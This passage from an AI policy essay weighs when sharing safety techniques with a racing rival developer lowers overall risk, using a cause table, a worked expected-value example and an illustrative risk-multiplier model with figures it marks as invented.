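| Cause | The rival's situation | What a donated technique can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | It doesn't know how to make its systems safer | Supply the missing knowledge |
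| Cost | It knows how, but can't spare the staff, computing power or performance | Help if it is cheaper than the methods the rival has |
| Haste | It could afford the work, but the delay might lose it the race | Help if it saves time |

A developer who doesn't see the danger needs different help from one who doesn't know how to prevent it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that a 2020 survey found 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. For a developer who sees no problem, an honest report of an accident, or a test that exposes a fault in its own model, would be more useful than an alignment technique.

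Among the leading developers, haste seems to matter more than ignorance, since existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, according to the Singapore Consensus. Fernández Domingos and Han concluded from their race experiment that people may take risks because competition makes them more worthwhile, and not only because they underestimate them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that a race would draw time and money away from safety research and make cooperation on it much harder. Lim and Kok report that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it from catching up, which suggests that haste is part of the problem in China too.

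Even if the risk comes from haste, alignment techniques could help, because the pressure to cut corners depends on how much time safety takes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models two economies that prioritize being ahead over being safe. Each cuts alignment to the minimum because a rival's lead is a more immediate danger than misalignment. This result depends on alignment slowing the growth of capabilities. If a technique removed that slowdown, neither side would gain speed by skipping alignment.

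Suppose winning a race is worth 100 to a developer, and each month of delay lowers its chance of winning by three percentage points. Careful training takes six extra months, which means an expected loss of 18. If the training prevents a 10% chance of losing 100 in a disaster, its expected benefit is only 10, so the developer skips it. A new technique that gives the same protection in two months reduces the expected loss from delay to 6, so the developer uses it, though its motives haven't changed. But if winning were worth 200, the expected loss from a two-month delay would be 12, and the developer would skip the training again.

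The first objection raises a related problem. A hurried rival will most readily adopt techniques that also improve its products, such as training on human ratings. But Guest and colleagues point out that companies already have good commercial reasons to develop those techniques. A technique that only prevents a rare catastrophe is more likely to be missing, but a rival is also less likely to use it.

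The rival's motives may change. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) says that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue. If Chinese developers come under more pressure to be careful, some techniques they would once have ignored could become useful to them.

### When a transfer lowers the total risk

Several of these effects can be combined in one calculation. Suppose a gift multiplies the rival's chance of building a dangerous system by c, the number of risky uses by u, and the chance that each use leads to a loss of control by f. As long as the risks are small, the gift multiplies the rival's total risk by c × u × f. If nobody else changes their behaviour, the gift makes the world safer when this product is below 1. The figures below are invented.

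| What the rival does with the technique | c | u | f | Change in the rival's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses it and becomes slightly more capable and bolder | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | −34% |
| Uses it and becomes much bolder | 1.1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | +38% |
| Uses it and becomes much more capable | 2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | +20% |
| Takes its ideas for other purposes but doesn't use it for safety | 1.1 | 1 | 1 | +10% |

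A transfer is therefore most likely to lower the risk under the following conditions:

- The rival lacks the technique, or has only a slower or more expensive version, and is willing to use it.
- The technique improves control much more than it improves capability.
- The rival would build and use the system anyway, or the technique is good enough to take the system all the way across the dangerous valley.
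- The technique will keep working as the rival's systems become more capable, or the donor says clearly where it stops working.
- The donor doesn't respond to a stronger rival by taking less care with its own systems.

Even if all of these hold, a donor that fears the rival's success more than its accidents may refuse to share the techniques. The transfer would still reduce the risk of losing control, but the donor would consider itself less safe.

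Some techniques fit these conditions better than others. Guest and colleagues suggest methods that detect when a system is behaving in an unfamiliar way, or that stop it from seeking more power than its task requires. These do more to prevent accidents than to improve a product, although the experts who reviewed the suggestions sometimes disagreed with them. Guest and colleagues also propose giving techniques with dangerous side effects only to people who work on safeguards, perhaps through national safety institutes, but a donor would find that restriction hard to enforce inside a rival state.

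RAND would start with subjects that reveal less, such as incident reporting and the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. Each country could learn from the other, since all three of China's AI regulations in early 2025 required some form of incident reporting, which the United States was still discussing. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the two countries could set up an alert system for AI incidents before they trust each other, as long as they recognise that they share vulnerabilities. Such contacts would also give each side's specialists a chance to learn why the other's safety is low before anyone decides which techniques to share.
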